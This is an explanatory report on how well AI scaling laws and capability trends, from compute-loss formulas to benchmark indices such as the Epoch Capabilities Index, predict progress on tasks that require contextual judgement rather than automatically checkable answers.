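# How well scaling trends predict AI progress on tasks that need contextual judgement

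## What scaling trends measure and what contextual judgement is

A scaling trend is a regular curve of AI performance against the amount of computing used to train a model, the model's average error in predicting text, or its release date. AI companies use these curves to plan training runs, and forecasters extend them to predict what AI will be able to do in a few years. Most of the points on the curves come from tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. But in much of the work people do for a living, such as deciding whether an article is ready to publish or choosing between two suppliers, nobody has fully written down the goal, and the person deciding may never find out whether the decision was right. AI might be worse at this kind of work, but the curves alone don't show whether it is improving as fast as on other tasks, more slowly,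 or not at all.

### Compute, loss and the scaling law

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) approximates it as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations.

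Training loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average of these errors over a sample of text. A model that gave the right token a probability of one quarter scores ln 4, about 1.39, on that token, and one that gave it a probability of 1 scores zero. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for tracking AI progress with perplexity, an equivalent measure that equals e raised to the loss. A loss of 1.97 is a perplexity of about 7.2, which means that on average the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among about seven equally likely tokens.

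A scaling law is a fitted formula for the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L the predicted loss. E is the irreducible error, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

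In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the five constants from data they recovered from a published chart, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their version is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. For Chinchilla it gives 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974. If compute increases tenfold, with parameters and tokens each growing about 3.2 times, the predicted loss falls by 0.053 to 1.921. Another tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.035, to 1.886. The formula has no term for what a model can do at 1.886 that it couldn't do at 1.974.

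In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the law is accurate in the middle of the range but off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data. They attribute the error to adding the two penalties, which treats the effects of model size and data as independent. Raising the sum to a fitted power cut the error from 5.2 to 0.7 percent on the largest held-out runs in their own experiments, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent at the same extreme in another group's data. At a loss near 2, a five percent error is 0.1, about twice the reduction Chinchilla would get from ten times the compute.

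### Three curves that share a name

The formula describes how a model's loss changes with the compute used to train it. Researchers plot this curve from training runs in which they vary the size of the model and the amount of text but keep the rest of the training setup the same.

A second plot keeps compute on the horizontal axis but puts the score on a downstream task on the vertical axis. A downstream task is one that somebody cares about, such as answering questions or fixing code. This curve is much less orderly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. On some of the others, performance jumps suddenly, gets worse as models grow, or gets worse and then recovers.

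Most public forecasts are based on plots of task score against release date. The forecaster plots the best result at each date from the models companies have released, rather than from a controlled experiment. The score might be the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single scale that combines many benchmarks) or a time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete). The date stands in for everything that changed between releases, which includes larger training runs but also better algorithms, better data, more compute used when answering and better tools around the model. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes better software as a leftward shift of the compute curve, because the same capability now takes less compute to reach.

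The trend combines growth in training compute with improvements in software. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about five times a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that a given capability needs about six times less compute each year. If capability depends on the product of the two, the effective total grows about thirtyfold a year, and raw compute supplies a little under half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The software figure is very uncertain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts an older estimate of 3 times a year, which covers only pretraining, with one of 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025. The newer estimate includes later training stages and measures how much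 less compute newer models need to reach a given level of capability. As the software figure rises from 3 to 60, compute's share falls from about 60 percent to under 30.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019, but that compute may not keep growing as fast through 2030. Slower compute growth alone could flatten a trend plotted against release date, even if every scaling law still held, so extrapolating that trend could overestimate progress.

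Trends plotted by date have already changed slope, and different measures did so at different times. The best score on Epoch's index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Progress Has Sped Up*. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at that time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

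### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

The likely reason is a later stage of training, which companies began to rely on heavily at about that time. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the developer gives the pretrained model a problem, such as a programming exercise, and the model writes many attempts. A program grades each attempt by running tests on the code or by comparing the final answer with a known one. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the ones that passed more likely, and the cycle repeats over many problems. The cycle can run an enormous number of times because no person has to read the attempts, but it works only on tasks that a program can grade. Developers also use reinforcement learning with other kinds of reward. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists being helpful, honest and harmless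 among the things this stage teaches, along with solving science problems and writing code.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure any of this. In Kaplan's figures, which Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, the OpenAI models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904 (OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable with Chinchilla's). But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, and scores only 137, so a forecaster working from loss alone would have ranked it above o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern over a longer period of OpenAI's data, where the loss hardly changed in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

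Such gains may not extend to work that no program can grade. Bengio and colleagues report that most evidence on reasoning techniques still comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about how far the gains extend.

### What makes a task one of judgement

Contextual judgement means deciding well when the goal is partly unstated, relevant facts lie outside the instructions, and no quick check shows whether the answer is right. Such decisions usually also leave room for competent experts to disagree about the answer, even after the fact.

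A programmer fixing a bug in software that has automated tests has an explicit goal, which is to make the failing test pass while the others keep passing. The facts the programmer needs are in the code. Running the tests takes seconds or minutes, and the result is the same whoever runs them.

Another example is a foundation officer choosing which of two research projects to fund. The foundation's mission statement won't specify how to weigh a safe, modest result against a long shot. Some of the facts that should decide the choice are in neither application, such as that the lead scientist is about to change jobs or that a rival group is a few months ahead. The outcome takes years to arrive, and even then the officer can't compare it with the rejected project, which never ran. Experienced reviewers may well disagree about which project to fund.

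A task can have these features to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how people grade it as well as on the task itself. Bengio and colleagues mention a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The task was checkable when graded by tests, but partly one of judgement when graded by the people who had to maintain the code.

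*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, observed that the tasks on which AI had caught up with people all needed no contextual information and took a qualified person only a few minutes. AI is no longer limited to such short tasks, as agents now complete software tasks that take people hours. The observation about context has held up better. Bengio and colleagues note that the longer software tasks on which today's trends are based still don't involve incomplete information, resource constraints or the need to coordinate with others.

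### Level gap, rate gap and plateau

Suppose a year's best model solves 80 percent of a set of checkable tasks and handles 40 percent of a set of judgement tasks to an expert's satisfaction. Three very different situations could produce these scores.

With a level gap, AI does worse on judgement tasks than on checkable ones but improves at the same rate on both. Performance on judgement tasks then trails by a roughly constant time, so a forecaster can use the curve for checkable tasks, shifted a few years later. With a rate gap, AI improves more slowly on judgement tasks, so the delay grows, and forecasts based on the checkable curve become less accurate the further ahead they extend. A plateau means performance on judgement tasks has stopped improving across model generations. Bengio and colleagues compare a stall in AI as a whole to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly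 from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

Telling these apart requires testing the same succession of models on both sets of tasks under the same conditions. Two generations are rarely enough. If every score has a standard error of three percentage points, a change in the gap between one generation and the next combines four such scores and has a standard error of six. Chance alone would then change the gap by 10 points or more about one time in ten, so a gap that widened from 20 points to 30 would not be strong evidence of a rate gap.

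The choice of scale can also create or hide a difference in rates. A rise from 90 to 95 percent and a rise from 40 to 45 percent are both five points, but the first removes half of the remaining failures and the second removes one in twelve. The choice of which models to count also affects the measured rate. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated*, Epoch AI prepares its data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can be mistaken for faster progress.

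Disagreement among experts makes progress harder to measure on tasks that need contextual judgement than on checkable tasks. If two reviewers agree with each other on 70 percent of grant proposals, a model that agrees with one of them 70 percent of the time is already doing as well as the other reviewer. A curve that levels off at 70 percent may reflect the limit of the measure, so it isn't good evidence that the model has stopped improving.

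### From compute to jobs

A forecast that starts with computing budgets and ends with people's work has to link compute to loss, loss to task scores, task scores to work that a competent person would accept, and accepted work to whole jobs.

The scaling law covers the step from compute to loss, the best tested of the four, although Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate from small models to large ones. Predicting scores from loss is harder. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even across different architectures, provided the pretraining data stay the same. But competing companies don't share their data, and reinforcement learning changes scores without changing loss. A forecaster who extrapolates scores by release date avoids both steps but doesn't know which ingredient is causing the trend.

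Whatever a scaling trend plots on its horizontal axis, benchmark scores leave out some of what practical work and whole jobs require. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model can score 90 percent on a programming benchmark without being able to build a working application. They also cite a study in which a model's accuracy when working alone was a poor guide to how well people performed with its help. A job also requires things that even good grading of a piece of work doesn't measure, such as noticing which task needs doing, knowing whom to ask, and answering for the result months later.

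## Controlled training runs: from compute to loss to task scores

The cleanest test of a scaling trend is to train a family of models that differ only in size and amount of training text, then check whether the small models' scores predict those of the large ones. Developers do this before expensive training runs because a failed large model costs far more than a small one.

### Predicting a score in two steps

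Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models to predict the test scores of two larger ones. The small models, which they call a ladder, came in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The larger models were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1 percent of the larger models' combined compute.

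The first step predicts a task loss. The researchers show a model a test question and measure how little probability it gives to the text of the correct answer, averaged over the answer's length. They fit this loss with the same kind of formula as ordinary training loss, separately for each test. The second step converts task loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Accuracy = T − R/(1 + e^(−k(L − M)))

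L is the task loss. T is the accuracy of a model with very low loss, and R is the drop from T to the accuracy of guessing. M is the loss at the middle of the drop, and k sets how steep the drop is.

One of the tests is HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Its fitted formulas are:

L = 0.50 + 11.23/N^0.20 + 60.37/D^0.26

Accuracy = 0.99 − 0.73/(1 + e^(−12.74(L − 0.77)))

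For the 7-billion-parameter target, the first formula gives 0.50 + 0.121 + 0.032, or 0.653, and the second converts that to an accuracy of about 86 percent. The actual accuracy was about 82 percent. The researchers' forecast used constants with more decimal places and missed by only 1.2 points, so rounding the constants can shift the prediction by a few points.

Errors in predicted loss matter most in the middle of the curve. At a loss of 0.77, the formula gives an accuracy of 62.5 percent. If the true loss is 3 percent higher or lower, accuracy is 57 or 68 percent respectively, more than five points off. The same 3 percent error changes the score by only about one point at a loss of 0.56, where accuracy is already about 94 percent, and by about as little at a loss of 1.0, where the model is barely better than guessing. Forecasts are therefore least certain when models are starting to get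 good at a task.

On some tests, accuracy rises much more steeply as loss falls. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that takes the wrong answers into account. With this version, on PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical objects, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to pure guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83 percent accuracy.

### How close the ladder came

With the original task loss, the forecasts missed by these amounts:

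| Test | What it asks about | Questions | Error at 7B (points) | Error at 13B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional exams | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday scenes | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
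| ARC-Easy | School science | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The errors are about 2 points or less on the first four tests and average 6.9 points on the other four. These are long extrapolations, since the two targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder. The ladder can't shrink much further without losing accuracy. When the researchers cut its compute from 3.2 percent of the smaller target's to 0.1 percent, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3 percent to about 12 percent.

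Noise explains more than subject matter does about which tests were hard to predict. Forecasts were accurate for social situations but poor for school science. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of their largest ladder model varied over its last ten saved versions, and the tests with the most variation tended to have the largest forecast errors. Small tests also add noise. A score near 50 percent on a 500-question test has a standard error of more than 2 points from chance alone.

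Accuracy is also hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct option of four a probability of 0.4. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets all of the remaining 0.6, it answers wrongly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the probability of the correct answer's text tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, the share fell to 40 percent, and scoring each answer as simply right or wrong lowered it further. Averaging over many questions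 doesn't remove the problem, because probability can shift from one wrong option to another and change the model's answer even when the correct option's probability stays the same.

### Averages, single tasks and the 39 percent

In an earlier and larger experiment, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three bodies of text. Many were over-trained, which means they had more training text than is optimal for their compute. Companies do this because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. The researchers predicted the loss of their two main target models to within 0.7 percent from experiments that used 300 times less compute.

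They then predicted the average error rate over 17 tests for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The forecast was off by 0.05, 0.14 or 2.94 percent of the true error rate, depending on the training text. Forecasts for individual tests were off by 2 to 82 percent. If a model gets 30 percent of the questions wrong, a forecast that is off by 80 percent would be either 6 or 54 percent. The 0.05 percent result was probably partly luck, since leaving one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the error to 10.64 percent.

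How predictable a task looks depends partly on the forecasting method. Of the single tests that Gadre and colleagues list, HellaSwag had the least accurate predictions, but its predictions were among the most accurate in the ladder study by Bhagia and colleagues. Gadre and colleagues predicted accuracy from a model's loss on general web text, using a simple exponential curve, while Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on the test's own answers and an S-shaped curve.

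The best-known negative result in this literature comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined all 46 tests on which Gadre and colleagues had data. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the tests (39 percent), and on some of the others they fluctuated or showed no trend. The results could also depend on incidental choices. On one reading-comprehension test, which training text looked better depended on the text used to measure loss. CommonsenseQA scores followed an erratic curve in one group's experiments and a smooth one in another's, and the two setups differed in details such as the number of answer options.

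The 39 percent is not an estimate of the share of human tasks on which AI progress is predictable, because the 46 tests aren't a random sample of those tasks. Gadre and colleagues had picked their 17 tests because at least one model with 154 million parameters beat guessing on each by 10 points, so some of the 46 may lack a trend because they were too hard for nearly every model in the study. Lourie and colleagues also count S-shaped curves as irregular, though the ladder method is built to fit that shape. They add that better techniques may overcome the difficulties they found.

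Researchers at Apple answered with a simpler method. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

C is training compute, and Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is 0.2 and a model starts at 5 percent on this scale, successive tenfold increases in compute raise its score to 15, 30, 47, 62 and 74 percent. The gains grow at first and then shrink, although the formula has only two constants and no break.

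The Apple group made 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the law to the runs that used less compute. Its predictions for larger runs were off by an average of 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points, and two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step curves often fitted the small models better but extrapolated worse. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the first step growing in the second.

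This is good evidence that the two-step method causes some of the trouble. It doesn't refute the 39 percent, because the Apple group tackled an easier problem. Its largest runs used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the runs behind the fit, and the fit excluded any result less than 5 points above guessing. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that differs by task, and only for a fixed mixture of training text. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing.

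Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formulas with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicts the rest of its accuracy curve on 66 tests. Its predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers fed the true future loss into those curves. So at least some of the irregular curves have a pattern that a flexible enough method can learn. The usual formulas also did about four times worse on unfamiliar model families than on repeats of familiar runs, so a curve fitted to one company's models may predict another's poorly.

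### Sudden jumps

Researchers can predict a large model's score from small models only if the small models show some sign of the ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating. If good judgement were emergent, flat scores across today's models would be weak evidence of how the next generation will score.

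In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Gadre and colleagues restate the argument as a formula. If an answer counts only when all of its ℓ tokens are right, the error rate is roughly 1 − PP^(−ℓ), where PP is the model's perplexity. For a ten-token answer, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.7 gets the whole answer right 3 percent of the time. That figure rises to 11 percent at a probability of 0.8, 35 percent at 0.9 and 60 percent at 0.95. When only complete answers count, steady improvement on individual tokens looks like almost no progress followed by a sudden climb.

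OpenAI used a smoother measure in the first well-known forecast of this type, for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company's 2023 technical report extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automated tests, from models that used a thousand times less compute. The forecast succeeded, but it predicted an average on a checkable task, and the report noted that performance on individual problems didn't always improve with scale.

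Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother metrics remove some jumps but not others. In some of the remaining cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two distinct groups instead of spreading around an average.

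Bhagia and colleagues also found a sudden jump in accuracy. Their main results use a format in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the text of each one. In the standard multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. Small models often do no better than guessing in this format, and the skill appears only at several billion parameters. During the training of the 7-billion-parameter target model, accuracy in the letter format rose sharply at around 70,000 steps on every test at once. The ladder of smaller models was no use for predicting the target's final MMLU score in this format. The researchers predicted that score to within half a point, but only by using data from the target's own training run, up to its halfway point.

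The questions were the same in both formats, so the models' knowledge of the answers had been growing smoothly, while their ability to use it in a slightly harder format appeared abruptly. Judgement tasks require far more of a model than choosing a letter. An expert who accepts or rejects a whole piece of work also applies a pass/fail metric, which can hide partial progress in the same way.

### Scores that fall as models grow

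Larger models do worse on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) reports on a public contest that offered prizes for finding such tasks and produced 11 datasets. It identifies four likely causes. A model may repeat a memorised phrase when the instructions call for something else, imitate bad patterns in its training text, solve an easier problem that resembles the one it was given, or draw the wrong lesson from correct but misleading examples.

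The fourth cause is the most relevant to judgement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task called hindsight neglect, in which the model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone pays 10 dollars for a 5 percent chance of winning 50, and wins. The bet was bad because its expected return was only 2.50 dollars. But in every example in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost. A model that learns from these examples to judge bets by their outcome will say the lucky bet was worth taking, and larger models did this more often.

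The downward trends often didn't last. This matters because telling a good decision from a lucky one is part of judgement, and it would be troubling if scale made models steadily worse at it. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports tests of larger models on the contest's 11 tasks, in which scores on 6 of them began to rise again. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made every inverse trend flat or U-shaped. A forecaster who had extended the original curves would have been wrong about the direction of change as well as the amount.

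Inverse scaling still occurs on ordinary tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. These problems make up between 3.9 and 11.3 percent of each benchmark. The paper calls the effect very large, but selecting problems because large models failed them will produce a large gap, partly by chance. Using more compute while answering can also make a model less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks, built for the purpose, on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. These tasks show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in real work.

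### Equal loss, similar capability

Although task scores are hard to predict, the evidence suggests that loss does indicate, within limits, what a model can do. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models from many training runs, plotting each one's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models trained on the same text fell close to a single curve, whatever their size, settings or architecture, and changing the text moved the whole curve.

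In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and build a research method on it. If two designs learn from the same data, the one that reaches a given loss with less compute is better, so researchers can compare them without predicting test scores. They checked the assumption on two designs that differ in where a stabilising step is placed in the model. On several easy tests, accuracy plotted against loss followed the same trend for both designs.

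This correspondence is weaker than it may sound. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy, and one of their models followed its curve on ARC-Challenge without ever doing better than guessing. Lourie and colleagues tested accuracy only on tasks that small models can do. The correspondence also doesn't show how fast a capability grows. Two models with equal loss could be equally good or equally bad at judgement, and a further drop in loss could improve their mathematics a lot and their judgement hardly at all. The correspondence is compatible with a level gap, a rate gap or a plateau.

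Predictions of task scores also fail when the training data differ. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Publicly available models from several developers also scored differently when their loss on test material was the same. Ge and colleagues suggest that averaging loss over all tokens hides the few that matter for a given skill, and they got better predictions by learning a weight for each token. Doing this for judgement would first require reliable judgement scores for dozens of models.

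Reinforcement learning also breaks the link between loss and task scores, so the link describes models at the end of pretraining, not the versions companies release.

### What the tests contain

Nearly all of these results come from multiple-choice questions with one answer marked correct. Bhagia and colleagues quote a HellaSwag item in which a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the correct continuation, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In one of the wrong ones, she gets into a bathtub with the dog.

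Choosing correctly takes knowledge about dogs and baths that the question doesn't state. Contextual judgement depends on a lot of this unstated knowledge. Social IQa tests knowledge of how people react to one another, which is closer to office life. Rising scores on such tests are fair evidence that scale improves one part of judgement.

The person who wrote the question has already done most of the judging, though. To turn the foundation officer's choice between two research projects into a test item, somebody would have to decide which facts to include, reduce the possible decisions to a few options and declare one of them correct. A model that chose well would show that it can weigh the facts it is given, but not that it would find out about the lead scientist's new job or suggest a small pilot grant instead of either project. Test writers also have good reason to leave out questions on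 which experienced reviewers disagree, because those questions have no answer key.

On some tests in the Apple study, a model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list. The answer may be a trivia fact, the solution to a mathematics problem or a working program. A computer can still check whether it is correct.

Rates of improvement vary widely even between tests that involve no judgement. In the curves fitted by Bhagia and colleagues, HellaSwag accuracy rises from about a third to well over 80 percent between the smallest ladder model and the 13-billion-parameter target, while Social IQa accuracy rises only from about 42 to about 60 percent. Both tests have answers that can be fully checked. If a judgement task improved at a third of HellaSwag's rate, that alone wouldn't show that judgement was the reason.

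The formula fitted to Social IQa levels off at about 64 percent even with unlimited parameters and data, because its constant term treats part of the answers' wording as unpredictable. This limit comes from the fit and the answer format, and a model that could compare the options side by side might well exceed it. Anyone who finds a plateau on a judgement task would need to check for similar causes before attributing it to the models.

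None of these studies had experts grade judgement tasks across a controlled family of models, which is the comparison that would separate a level gap from a rate gap. This would be hard to do with a ladder of small models. A funding recommendation from a model with 190 million parameters would be worthless, and one from a model with 1.3 billion probably not much better, so the experts' grades would stay flat, as small models' scores do when they have to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Gadre and colleagues list later training and performance in real use among the things their work leaves out. A useful experiment would need models that are large enough to attempt the work and have had the later training that makes them usable, and few groups outside the big AI companies can afford to train a whole family of those.

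## Trends across released models

Researchers who can't afford to train a family of models can compare the hundreds of models that already exist. These differ in data, design and later training as well as in compute, so a plot of their scores against compute is scattered. But models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, and researchers can use that pattern to place models from many developers on one scale.

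### From many scores to a few factors

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), collected the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks covering exam knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming and truthfulness. The models came from 21 families, such as Llama 2, which includes models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which have had pretraining but no later training.

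The first step is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the eight scores that accounts for the most variation between the models, then a second combination for the variation that remains, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97 percent. The first component is roughly an overall score, the second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

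The second step relates these components to compute, separately for each family:

S = θ log C + ν

S is a model's position on the components and C is its training compute. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a family turns compute into capability. On the first component, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of 0.52 points in the Llama 2 family but only 0.13 in the older OPT family. The straight lines fitted well, with R² above 0.9 in every family shown (1 would be a perfect fit), though the Llama 2 line was fitted to only three models, so a close fit was very likely.

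The third step predicts a harder task from the components. Written for a success rate P, the formula is:

log(P/(1 − P)) = β·S + α

The constants β and α depend on the task but not on the family. Ruan and colleagues used this formula to predict GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-shaped curves once the data included enough models, and the researchers could predict these abilities from models smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Between 10 and 20 well-chosen models were enough to reproduce many of the main results.

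The formula can express three ways in which performance on judgement tasks could lag behind performance on checkable ones. With a level gap, a judgement task has the same β as a checkable task but a lower α. With a rate gap, its β is smaller. With a plateau, P stops rising while S continues to rise. Finding out which is true doesn't require training a model, but it does require values of P for judgement tasks. The agent tests used in the study don't provide these because they are scored automatically.

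### How the relation drifts after later training

Most people use models that have been trained further after pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well such models can score given their pretraining compute. They gathered results for about 5,000 models and tested some 2,000 more. For each benchmark, they then fitted an S-shaped curve showing the score that 98 percent of models at a given level of compute should not exceed.

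| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling at 10^24 operations (percent) | Drift between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8 | Some |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0 | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional exams | 56.3 | Little |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9 | Upward |
| MuSR | Deductions from short stories | 53.5 | Little |
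| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | Little |

To measure drift, Zhang and colleagues fitted the ceiling to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using four periods, the last of which ended in March 2025. On four benchmarks, the share of new models under the old ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In mathematics, more than the intended 2 percent of new models scored above it. Base models scored well below the ceiling in mathematics and instruction-following but close to it on exam knowledge, so later training had more room to raise scores in the first two.

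A trend by date therefore combines different sources of improvement on different tests. Mathematics gained from growing compute and from better training at the same compute, while four of the other tests gained mainly from compute. MuSR is the closest of the six to contextual judgement, because its stories leave much unstated, and it was in the slower group. The exam and science questions were also in that group, although their answers are as easy to check as those in mathematics. Developers' training priorities explain this split better than ease of checking does.

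The evidence for stability is limited. It comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and each test covered only about three months ahead. Taking compute into account also improved the predictions less than one might expect from the smooth curves. The share of models under the ceiling missed its target by 2.2 percentage points on average with the S-shaped curve, and by 3.6 points with a flat line that ignored compute.

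### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also reduces many scores to a common factor, but it keeps only one and can combine models that took different tests. It uses a formula from educational testing:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

P is the expected score of a model on a benchmark, C is now the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If a is 1, a model scores 73 percent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 27 percent when it is one unit below. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. It can then rate a new model from hard benchmarks alone, because other models have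 scores on both those benchmarks and easier ones.

Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The *Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score would have reached only about 168 by then, so the best models were around half a year ahead of that trend.

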